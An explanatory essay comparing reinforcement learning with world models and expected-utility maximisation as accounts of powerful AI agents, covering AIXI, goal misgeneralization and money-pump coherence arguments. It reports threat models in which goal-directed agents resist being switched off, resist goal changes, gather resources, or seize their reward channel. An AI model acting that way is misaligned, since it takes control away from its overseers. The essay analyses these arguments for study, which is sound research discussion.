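# What form powerful AI agents will take: reinforcement learning with a world model, or expected-utility maximisation

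## Reinforcement learning, world models and expected utility: the basic terms

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over many steps, taking in observations and choosing actions as it goes. Developers want agents that can run projects, such as a research programme or a business, for months without anyone approving each step. The questions here are what will be inside such a system and whether its behaviour will fit one consistent scale of preferences.

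Some people expect powerful AI agents to be systems of learned parts, roughly like the brain, with a model of the world learned from prediction, habits learned from reward, and planning on top. Others start from decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. They expect that as an agent becomes more capable, it will come closer to maximising the expected value of a single utility function. A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how much the agent prefers it.

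These ideas are compatible, since reinforcement learning with a world model describes an agent's machinery and expected-utility maximisation mainly describes its behaviour. A brain-like machine could in principle behave like a maximiser. But the ideas lead to different predictions about what an agent will do in an unfamiliar situation. Someone who sees the agent as a maximiser will ask which action best serves its goal, while someone who sees it as a system of learned parts will ask what its training rewarded and what its world model covers.

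### Learning from reward and learning from prediction

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy as a set of probabilities over actions, given the task and everything the agent has seen and done so far. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical settings.

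The return is the total reward from some moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step later counts as 9, and one that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1. A value function is a learned estimate of the return to expect from a situation or an action. Value and reward can differ widely. For example, a quiet move in chess brings no reward, because the only reward comes at the end of the game, but it has a high value if it usually leads to a win.

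An agent can learn values by playing to the end many times and averaging the returns. *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* explains temporal-difference learning, a method that often does better. This method moves the estimate for one situation towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a corridor leads to a room with a value of 10, with no reward along the way. The corridor's value moves towards 9, and the value of whatever leads to the corridor then moves towards 8.1. Many systems use an actor-critic design, which combines a policy (the actor) with a value function (the critic). The actor picks actions, and the critic estimates their value to train the actor.

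A world model is a learned predictor of what happens next. Zhu warns that people use the term loosely, for video generators and simulators among other things. The kind that matters for planning takes a possible action as input and predicts what would follow.

Such a model can come from self-supervised learning, where a system learns to predict parts of the data from other parts, without labels or reward. Writers in this debate often call this unsupervised learning. By predicting the next frame of a video, a system learns how events usually unfold, and if the recordings also include actions, it can learn what effects those actions have. A system can instead use the same recordings to predict the demonstrator's next action, which is called imitation learning and produces a policy directly. Zhu points out that a system trained this way has no means of improving on the demonstrator, and that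 its small errors lead it into situations the recordings do not cover.

Model-free reinforcement learning learns a policy or a value function directly from reward, without using a world model. Model-based reinforcement learning uses a world model either to plan (to compare possible courses of action by their predicted consequences before acting) or to generate imagined experience to learn from.

### Two levers

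Suppose a rat has two levers. The left one gives cheese, which brings a reward of 10, and the right one gives water, which brings a reward of 4. If the rat is a model-free learner, then after enough practice it estimates a reward of 10 for left and 4 for right, and presses the lever with the higher estimate. These estimates don't include the fact that the left lever produces cheese.

Now the experimenter feeds the rat cheese in its home cage until cheese is worth nothing to it, and then returns it to the levers. The model-free learner corrects its estimates by this rule:

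new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

With a learning rate of 0.5, each correction closes half the gap between the estimate and the reward. On the first trial the learner presses left, because 10 is more than 4, gets a reward of 0 and lowers its estimate to 5. Since 5 is still more than 4, it presses left again, gets 0 again and lowers the estimate to 2.5. It then switches to right on the third trial. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would have pressed left nine times before switching.

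A planner instead has the information that left leads to cheese, right leads to water, and cheese is now worth 0. It compares 0 for cheese with 4 for water and presses right on the first trial. The new value of cheese also applies to every other route to cheese, such as a third lever or a door at the end of a maze, whereas the model-free learner has to correct its estimate for each route separately.

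Planning has drawbacks too. If someone rewires the levers overnight, the planner uses a wrong model until it learns of the change. The number of sequences to compare also grows quickly with the number of presses. Ten presses on two levers make 1,024 possible sequences, while the model-free learner only reads two numbers for each choice. Researchers describe this as the difference between direct optimisation, which searches afresh for each choice, and amortised optimisation, which does the computation once, in training.

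Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, quoted in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* (2020), matches model-free methods to what psychologists call habits, and model-based methods to goal-directed behaviour. A stimulus triggers a habit more or less automatically, while goal-directed behaviour depends on knowledge of what goals are worth and which actions lead to them. In a reply to that essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that model-free agents can pursue goals too. He points to OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which learned the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II by model-free methods and still look fairly goal-directed to him. He sees a smooth spectrum between habit and the pursuit of goals.

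### Expected utility

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with their probabilities as weights:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always chooses an action with the highest expected utility.

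The encyclopedia's example is a walk with a 60 per cent chance of rain. Taking an umbrella leaves the walker dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Without it, the walker has a 60 per cent chance of getting wet (utility 0) and a 40 per cent chance of staying dry and unencumbered (utility 10). The expected utility of going without is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella.

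The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If carrying the umbrella has a utility of 4, getting wet without it 2, and staying dry without it 8, the ranking of the three outcomes is unchanged. But leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice. A utility function therefore represents how strong preferences are relative to one another. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change any choice.

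Most decision theorists now treat utility as a measure of preference, not of money or pleasure. Expected utility theory can serve as advice about how people should choose, as a description of how they do choose, or as a prediction of their choices that makes no claim about the process behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it often fails to predict what people choose. In the debate about AI, the theory is mostly used to predict the behaviour of agents more consistent than people. The usual grounds for this prediction are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and the claim that an agent that violates them is open to a sure loss.

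### Computing utilities, behaving as if, and pursuing far-reaching goals

Someone who predicts that advanced AI "will maximise expected utility" may mean that it will compute utilities explicitly, that it will behave as if it did, or that it will pursue far-reaching goals. People often don't distinguish between these claims, although evidence for one may not support the others.

Whether a system computes something explicitly depends on what happens inside it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but runs no search for ways to do so. Its designers did the optimising. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) compares two players of noughts and crosses. One searches through the possible continuations of the game for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a giant table that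 covers every position. They play identically under the normal rules. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching player still plays perfectly, but the player with the table loses to almost anyone. It can thus be impossible to tell from behaviour in familiar situations how a system works inside, but changing the situation can give some evidence.

The as-if claim is only about behaviour, and in its loosest form it is true of any behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, because there is always a function that rates exactly that history above all others. In this sense, even a creature that only twitches maximises a utility function. Grace (2021) accepts this in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, although she defends a link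 between consistent preferences and goals.

The claim has more content once someone specifies what the utility function can depend on. The model-free rat's two wasted presses fit a function that ranks "left, left, then right" above every other sequence of presses, but that function doesn't help predict what the rat will do in a new cage. Because the rat has already eaten all the cheese it wants, the presses don't fit a function that counts only food at its current worth to the rat. Whether people agree that an AI system "has" a utility function depends largely on which of these kinds of function they would accept.

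Far-reaching goals concern outcomes well beyond the task at hand, in time or in the number of things they affect. A system can score options explicitly without having such goals. In a passage quoted in Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but has no wider aim driving its operations. By contrast, many people pursue plans for decades, although, as Shah observes, the brain has no goal written into it from which it works out their actions.

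Most warnings of catastrophe rest on this last claim. In Shah's account, calling an agent goal-directed is useful because it lets people predict what the agent will do in new circumstances. For example, they can predict that it will stop them from switching it off, because it can't reach its goal while it is off. The loose as-if claim doesn't support predictions like this.

### Why reward is not the agent's utility

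Reward is a number that the training process uses to change the policy between actions. Utility, if the agent has such a thing, is what its own choices aim at. Choosing the reward therefore doesn't settle what the agent wants. *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) points out that in the standard set-up the policy picks each action without access to the reward signal. At most, training can leave the agent with some internal stand-in for whatever earned reward. The essay compares this with evolution, which selected humans for replication. Few people care about replication for its own sake; if more did, far more would donate sperm and eggs.

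The same essay imagines an agent that learns to find the exit in mazes where the exit door is always red. Its trainers freeze the policy and put the agent into mazes with blue doors and red objects. It may still find the door, or it may blunder into walls. It may also run competently to the red objects, because reaching the door and reaching something red earned the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues later produced a real case in *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022). They trained an agent to reach a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent navigated skilfully to the wrong place.

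Alex Turner draws a stronger conclusion in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so an agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin will come to seek out rubbish and bins, and will probably not come to seek reward for its own sake. An obvious objection is that some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these guarantees require exploration that no real-world agent carries out, since an agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself.

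His argument has limits, some of which he states. It addresses model-free methods that adjust the policy directly, and he expects trained agents to care about reward to some extent, as many people do. The argument looks weakest for a planner that ranks imagined futures by their predicted reward, because such an agent uses its estimate of reward as a utility function.

### Systems that are not agents

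Some researchers would rather not build agents. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, describes advanced AI as a collection of services that each perform a bounded task, with no single system pursuing long-term aims of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without acting in it. To keep it non-agentic, they would, among other measures, train it on a fixed objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world.

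Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools are under pressure to become agents. Part of the pressure is economic. Drivers want directions only because they want to arrive. If human approval takes up half the time of every trading decision, better software can at most double the speed of the whole process, so firms have a reason to remove the human. The rest of the pressure comes from how systems learn. The methods that teach a system to choose actions can also teach it which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run, and a system that makes those choices well can learn more with less data and computation.

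Gwern adds a proof that the best agent can always do at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can refrain from acting. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. Gwern also concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents. The economic argument is more convincing than the proof because it assumes only competition and impatient customers, but it doesn't show how the agent works internally. A trading firm that drops human approval, for example, gains the same speed from a system of trained habits as from an explicit maximiser.

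## AIXI: the ideal expected-utility maximiser

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that collects as much reward as possible in an environment it initially knows nothing about. Computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. It is the most exact statement of the view that an ideally capable agent maximises expected utility, because a single equation specifies what the agent believes, what it wants and how it chooses. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter calls it a gold standard for practical programs to aim at. No computer can run AIXI, so researchers use it to study ideal behaviour and what real systems have to give up.

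### The equation

AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the world. A program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the observations and rewards that follow. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the rule for choosing an action at time t, which is easier to read in two lines:

w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which U(q, a_1 … a_{t+m}) = o_1 r_1 … o_{t+m} r_{t+m}

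a_t* = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{o_t r_t} … max_{a_{t+m}} Σ_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} [r_t + … + r_{t+m}] × w

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and m is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

The first line measures how plausible one possible history is, from the agent's first step to m steps into the future. ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight, so simple hypotheses count for more than complicated ones. The agent learns through the condition on q. A program counts only if it reproduces every observation and reward so far, so each new observation eliminates the programs that predicted something else.

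The second line describes the planning. The square bracket holds the total reward from now to the horizon. Each Σ averages over what the environment might do next, and each max selects the agent's best action. That action can depend on what the agent has observed, so the result is a contingent plan rather than a fixed list of actions. AIXI carries out only the first action, observes what happens and repeats the calculation. Veness and colleagues also give an equivalent form for environments that involve chance. In that form, each hypothesis is a set of probabilities, and its weight depends on the length of its shortest description.

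If the shortest description of the true environment has K bits, the expected squared errors in AIXI's predictions provably add up to at most K × ln 2 over its lifetime. For a 1,000-bit description, the total is at most about 693 however long the agent runs, so the errors must shrink towards zero. This bound covers only predictions about what follows the actions the agent actually takes.

### A toy version

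Suppose AIXI has two levers, and only two programs fit everything it has seen. In both programs, the left lever always gives a reward of 6. The right lever always gives 0 in the first program, which is 2 bits long, and 10 in the second, which is 3 bits long. (Real programs would be much longer.) The programs have weights of 1/4 and 1/8, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The equation uses the raw weights instead of these probabilities, which scales every total by the same amount and doesn't change the choice.

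With one press remaining, pressing left yields 6 and pressing right yields 1/3 × 10 = 3.33 on average, so AIXI presses left. With four presses remaining, pressing left every time yields 24. Pressing right first yields 3.33 on average and also reveals which program is true. If right yields 10, AIXI presses it three more times for another 30. If it yields nothing, AIXI presses left three times for another 18. The average total is 3.33 + 1/3 × 30 + 2/3 × 18 = 25.33, so AIXI presses right first.

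This agent needs no separate drive to explore. It tries the doubtful lever because the information is worth more than the 2.67 it expects to lose on the first press. With three presses remaining, both plans have an expected total reward of 18, and with two, exploring has the lower expected total.

### Why no computer can run it

To calculate w, a computer would have to find out which programs reproduce the history. Some programs run for a very long time before they output anything, and others run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell these apart. A computer's estimates would approach the true weights as it ran more programs for longer, but it could never establish how close they were. *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (2010) describes this as the main difficulty in computing AIXI.

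The search would require too much computation even with a perfect model. Noughts and crosses, as Veness and colleagues set it up, has 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations. A full search that treats every observation as possible after every action has about 177,000 branches for one step and about 31 billion for two.

Hutter's AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI. At each decision, it runs every program shorter than l bits for fewer than t steps and follows the one for which it can prove the highest reward. It therefore misses any strategy that needs a longer program or more time, or whose reward it cannot prove. It is still far too slow to be practical, since there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits.

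### Monte Carlo AIXI

Veness and colleagues built a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary workstation. They kept the division between a model and a planner, but replaced each with one that needs less computation.

The agent's model replaces the set of all programs with prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of experience from the most recent bits. In most of the games, the trees could look back 96 bits. The agent averages over all such trees, giving more weight to simpler ones. Computing this average directly would take an astronomical amount of time, but an algorithm called context tree weighting computes it in a number of steps proportional to the depth of the trees.

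The planner replaces the full search with sampling. The agent uses its model to simulate a possible future a few steps long, adds up the reward, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. It runs more simulations of actions that have turned out well, but still tries the neglected ones. With unlimited simulations, its estimates converge on those of the full search.

The agent started with no knowledge of the rules and came close to the best possible score on eight small games. The table gives the resources it needed on five of them and its average reward per move. The last column shows the reward for a simpler planner that used the same model and sampled futures for each first move, but didn't build a search tree. The games have different reward scales, so rewards are comparable only within a row.

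| Game | Moves of experience | Search time per move | Reward with tree search | Reward with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

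In extended tiger, the player has to find out which of two doors hides a tiger. Listening only helps while the player is sitting, and the doors only open once the player has stood up. The order of actions therefore matters, and this was the only game in which the simpler planner failed badly. In most of the others a good model was enough, which Veness and colleagues attribute to how little multi-step planning their games required.

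They also tried a version of Pac-Man in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

The approximation's designers acknowledge two main limitations. It does badly in any world that short suffix trees can't predict, and they thought it unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound. Unlike AIXI in the lever example, it also can't look far enough ahead to work out when exploring is worthwhile, so the designers made it take random actions during learning. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) extends the model by letting designers supply background knowledge as logical statements. This makes the agent more useful but moves it further from AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of its environment.

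### Self-AIXI and an agent without a world model

In a preliminary experiment, Veness and colleagues trained a predictor on the moves their agent's search had chosen, then used its predicted moves instead of random ones in the search's simulations. The agent did better in the cheese maze. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, takes this idea to its limit.

Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture of hypotheses about the environment and adds a mixture of hypotheses about its own policy. As *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains, it gives more weight to the candidate policies that best predict its actions. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as it predicts it will, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. A chess player does something similar when they consider each legal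 move and judge how well they usually do from the resulting position. Each choice can improve a little on the predicted behaviour, and Self-AIXI learns to predict the improved behaviour, so its next estimates assume a better policy.

In the lever example, suppose four presses remain and Self-AIXI predicts that after this one it will press left whatever happens. Then pressing right first is worth only 3.33 + 18 = 21.33, compared with 24 for pressing left. The agent therefore never finds out about the right lever, which AIXI would have tried. Under suitable assumptions, Self-AIXI reaches the same value as AIXI in the long run, but it has to explore enough to learn the facts it would miss by following its habits.

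The original proof also assumes that the agent's true policy is among the candidates, but, as *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out, it doesn't construct a set of candidates that contains this policy. Constructing one is circular, because the policy itself depends on the candidates. The paper fills this gap with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device, and answers at random where a definite answer would create a contradiction. The paper also suggests that Self-AIXI resembles human planning, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

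In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) remove the world model altogether. They note that every established optimal agent for this general setting had been model-based, although most practical reinforcement learning is model-free. Their agent, AIQI, predicts only the return that will follow each action. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, and occasionally a random one. It weighs hypotheses about its own future returns, so it never simulates the environment.

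Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's expected return eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible. An earlier theorem rules this out for AIXI in general when the margin is less than a quarter of the full range of returns, because AIXI never acts at random. For AIQI's guarantee to hold, the predictor's hypotheses must include the truth about the agent's own returns, which again calls for reflective oracles. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best that anyone could do from its current position, so an agent that has ruined its prospects through a random action can still count as nearly optimal.

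### The choice of prior

The weights in AIXI's equation depend on the machine U, because a program that is short in one programming language can be long in another. In the lever example, if the generous program took 12 bits instead of 3, its probability would fall from 1/3 to 1/1,025, and trying the right lever would be worthwhile only if more than 1,536 presses remained.

The choice of machine has only a limited effect on pure prediction, because incoming data correct the forecasts, but an agent can avoid the data that would correct it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that this can make AIXI perform very badly. They construct a "dogmatic prior", which gives a high probability to a world where any departure from some chosen policy leads to zero reward for ever. This world looks the same as an ordinary one as long as the agent follows the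 policy, so the agent never gets evidence against it.

Suppose the prior gives 90 per cent to a world where left pays 6 and one press of the right lever ends all reward. Pressing right then has an expected reward of at most 1 per press, compared with 6 for left. So AIXI will never press right, however long it runs, even if the right lever really pays 10.

Leike and Hutter show that a suitable prior of this kind can make AIXI follow any computable policy, as long as the policy's expected reward doesn't fall too close to zero. The result also undermines Shane Legg and Hutter's well-known measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its reward across all computable environments, weighted by a prior. AIXI gets the top score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. With other priors, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

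One reply is that such priors are unnatural, because the machine that defines them has a particular policy and punishment built in. This is plausible, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. We could require that programs have short translations into some standard language, but then we would have to justify the choice of standard language. Another reply is to add exploration, as an agent called BayesExp does. BayesExp approaches optimal performance on average whatever its prior, but it has to take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to sharply reduce its reward.

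AIXI still describes ideal choice given a prior, but the objection weakens the claim that greater intelligence leads to one particular way of behaving. Two agents with the same goal and unlimited computing power can behave quite differently for their entire lifetimes.

### Agents inside their world

In AIXI's equation, each program receives the agent's actions from outside. The programs can describe everything that happens to the agent's inputs, but not the machinery that computes its actions. Real agents run on hardware that can overheat, lose power or come under someone else's control, and they share the world with other agents.

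*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains why other agents are a problem for AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses cover only environments that a computer can at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than that. If the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment isn't among the first one's hypotheses, and the guarantee of good predictions no longer applies. The paper instead proposes an agent whose hypotheses cover whole universes, including the agent's own actions.

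Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, formalise the usual criticisms of AIXI and prove that the failures occur. They focus on a variant that predicts its actions and observations together, which suggests that adding the agent's actions to its model isn't enough to solve the problem. Reflective oracles let agents of equal power include each other among their hypotheses, but they don't help an agent when someone is about to unplug its hardware.

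AIXI maximises the expected sum of the rewards it receives, so if it could take over the channel that delivers them, and its model predicted this, it would have reason to do so. Turner's argument against reward-seeking has little force for such a planner. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over the agent's history, and proves that an optimal policy still exists. In principle, a designer could then specify a goal other than reward, but would still have to find a way to express any goal about the outside world in terms of what the agent observes and does.

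### What AIXI shows about real agents

AIXI shows that an agent's world model, planner and goal can be separate parts. The weights w are the model, the alternating averages and choices are the planner, and the bracketed sum is the goal. A designer can change one without changing the others, as researchers did when they replaced reward with a general utility function, or tried a simpler planner on the same suffix trees.

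Agents with limited computation may not have AIXI's separate world model and planner. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of the expected-utility picture. Planning with a world model takes computation every time the agent acts. Monte Carlo AIXI needed 12.6 seconds of search per move in extended tiger, while a learned policy would need only a quick pass through a network. Even with unlimited computation, an agent doesn't need the two parts, since AIQI gets close to the best possible return in the long run without a world model or a planner.

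Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a world model and a goal. An agent that always presses the left lever may have reward as its goal but a world model that wrongly predicts no reward from the right lever. Or its world model may correctly predict a reward of 10 from the right lever, while its goal is something else that comes with the left. A designer could identify AIXI's world model and goal by reading its equation, and could change the goal by rewriting the bracket. A network trained on reward, however, may have no separate component that holds its goal.

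## The money-pump argument that capable agents become expected-utility maximisers

AIXI maximises expected reward because Hutter built the maximisation into its definition. Developers don't do this with systems that learn, so anyone who expects such systems to become expected-utility maximisers has to explain what would push them that way. The usual explanation is that agents with inconsistent preferences lose things they value for nothing in return, and that capable agents will stop doing this. (Steven Byrnes has a separate argument, based on how agents achieve difficult feats.)

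### A trader who pays to go in circles

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales describes a trader who prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and who will pay a penny for each swap. If the trader starts with an apple and £1 and a dealer offers the three swaps in turn, the trader ends up with an apple and 97p. After 33 rounds, the trader has an apple and 1p.

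Philosophers call this a money pump. The trader got what they preferred at every step, so bad luck and false information don't explain the loss. Their strategy is dominated, meaning another available strategy is better in at least one respect they care about and worse in none. Refusing every swap would have left them with the same apple and more money.

Preferences between gambles can cause the same trouble. Suppose a trader prefers an apple to a banana, but also prefers a ticket that gives a banana on heads and a carrot on tails to a ticket that gives an apple on heads and a carrot on tails. They hold the apple ticket and pay 1p to swap it for the banana ticket. If the coin lands heads, they pay another 1p to swap the banana for an apple. They end up with what the original ticket would have given them, but have lost 2p on heads or 1p on tails. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compares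 this to paying a cent to throw a switch and another cent to throw it back.

The fruit pump works only on a trader who considers each offer on its own. A trader who knows about all three swaps and reasons backwards from the last one will realise that buying the carrot leads to buying back the apple. They prefer a banana to an apple, so they will stop at the banana. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes more elaborate pumps meant to work even on agents who know every offer in advance.

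### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences fit a utility function. Their theorem concerns preferences between prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** Given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
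- **Transitivity:** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- **Continuity:** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is large enough.

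An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents the agent as maximising expected utility. The fruit trader violates transitivity, and the ticket trader violates independence.

This result is about how to represent preferences. Someone who knows that an agent satisfies the axioms can describe its choices with a utility function, but the theorem gives no reason to think that any particular person or machine satisfies them. It also doesn't mention trades or losses. To get a prediction about AI from it, we need a further argument that capable systems will satisfy the axioms. (Whether current language models do is a question for experiments.)

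Two later theorems fill some of the gaps. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage derived them from the agent's preferences, so an agent that satisfies his axioms acts as if it had consistent beliefs as well as consistent desires. But his theorem isn't about losses either.

The complete class theorem covers policies for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. Such a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a probability above zero.

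For example, suppose the walker in the umbrella example (5 with the umbrella, 0 or 10 without it) can also take a poncho, with a utility of 2 in rain and 6 in the dry. The poncho isn't the best choice at any probability of rain. It is also dominated, because a coin toss between the umbrella and nothing averages 2.5 in rain and 7.5 in the dry. However, the example starts with utilities, and in effect the theorem does too, because it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

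### From losses to utility functions

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro brought these ideas into the discussion of AI risk. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he claimed that a system can always represent its preferences by expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without benefit. Yudkowsky developed the argument in 2015 and again in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019). It has four steps:

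1. If no utility function represents an agent's choices, there is some situation in which the agent will follow a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently capable agents won't follow dominated strategies.
3. So a utility function represents the choices of any sufficiently capable agent.
4. Agents of this kind are likely to gather resources and to resist shutdown or changes to their goals.

Yudkowsky supports step 1 by pointing out that many theorems lead to the same structure. He thinks no rival to expected utility has comparable support.

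Early versions of the argument relied on self-modification for step 2. An AI is software, so if it notices that its preferences are making it lose resources, it may be able to rewrite them. Bales doubts that we should expect this. He argues instead that the development process should remove behaviour that interferes with competence, because developers put a lot of work into making systems competent, keep the versions that perform best, and increasingly use AI to improve the training of other AI.

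### Does every agent already maximise something?

Shah objects in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that step 3 is too weak to support step 4. Even a creature that only twitches maximises some utility function, so a capable agent could satisfy step 3 without pursuing goals in any ordinary sense.

Bales shows that even the fruit trader can be described as a maximiser if they value a banana more than an apple at time 1, a carrot more than a banana at time 2, and an apple more than a carrot at time 3. On that description, the trader paid three pennies for exactly the sequence they wanted.

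Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised a related problem in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). If an agent's preferences are about whole histories, no behaviour counts as inconsistent. If they are about the state of the world at a moment, choices that look inconsistent may mean only that the agent's preferences changed between them. Someone who buys a coat in October and sells it at a loss in April hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

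In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) argues that anyone who makes the money-pump argument has to specify what the agent's preferences are about. An agent might pay for a series of ice-cream swaps that leaves it with the flavour it started with. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and we can expect it to stop, but if it cares about sequences of trades, it has no reason to stop. Specifying the preferences answers the objection that the argument can't predict anything, but the prediction then depends on facts about the agent that the theorems don't supply.

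Grace replies to Shah more fully, arguing that consistency can make some behaviour more likely even if it rules none out. In her view, the relevant consistency is between an agent's behaviour and the preferences it actually has, not preferences an observer could invent for it.

Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership without morning classes, when they could have had one for $5. If the program wants its user to have money and a gym membership, but weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change. An observer could instead suppose that it wanted this exact sequence.

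The pressure to change can come from the program itself, from developers who don't want to waste money, or from competition with less wasteful programs. Grace expects the result to resemble the original agent, with less conflict among its preferences. Suppose an agent sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes as worth fifteen. It is more likely to settle on about twelve than to develop a taste for the exact sequence of trades it has made. It will then get more of what it wants from the same resources, which makes it more goal-directed in Shah's sense.

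This is a good answer to the claim that consistency implies nothing about behaviour. But it assumes that the system has something like preferences, and that someone or something can notice the conflict and correct it. Grace also says we don't know how strong the pressure is. Humans have evidently not become fully consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, although computers have done some things much faster than evolution did.

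### Preferences with gaps

Thornley disputes step 1. He argues that none of the theorems people cite in support of it shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Some, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, don't involve dominated strategies. Others, like the complete class theorem, assume that preferences are complete. Dutch book arguments show that an agent can be led into a sure loss, but they constrain only its degrees of belief, not its preferences.

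Most of the dispute is about the completeness axiom, which says that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. An agent that has to choose will choose something, but it can still lack a preference without being indifferent. Thornley calls this a preferential gap and distinguishes it from indifference by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either one if it gains an extra dollar. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none if the egg comes with a dollar.

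The agent prefers the egg (A) to the egg minus a dollar (A-minus), but has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences. If we represented each lack of preference as equal utility, A would have the same utility as B, and B the same utility as A-minus. A and A-minus would then have the same utility, although the agent prefers A.

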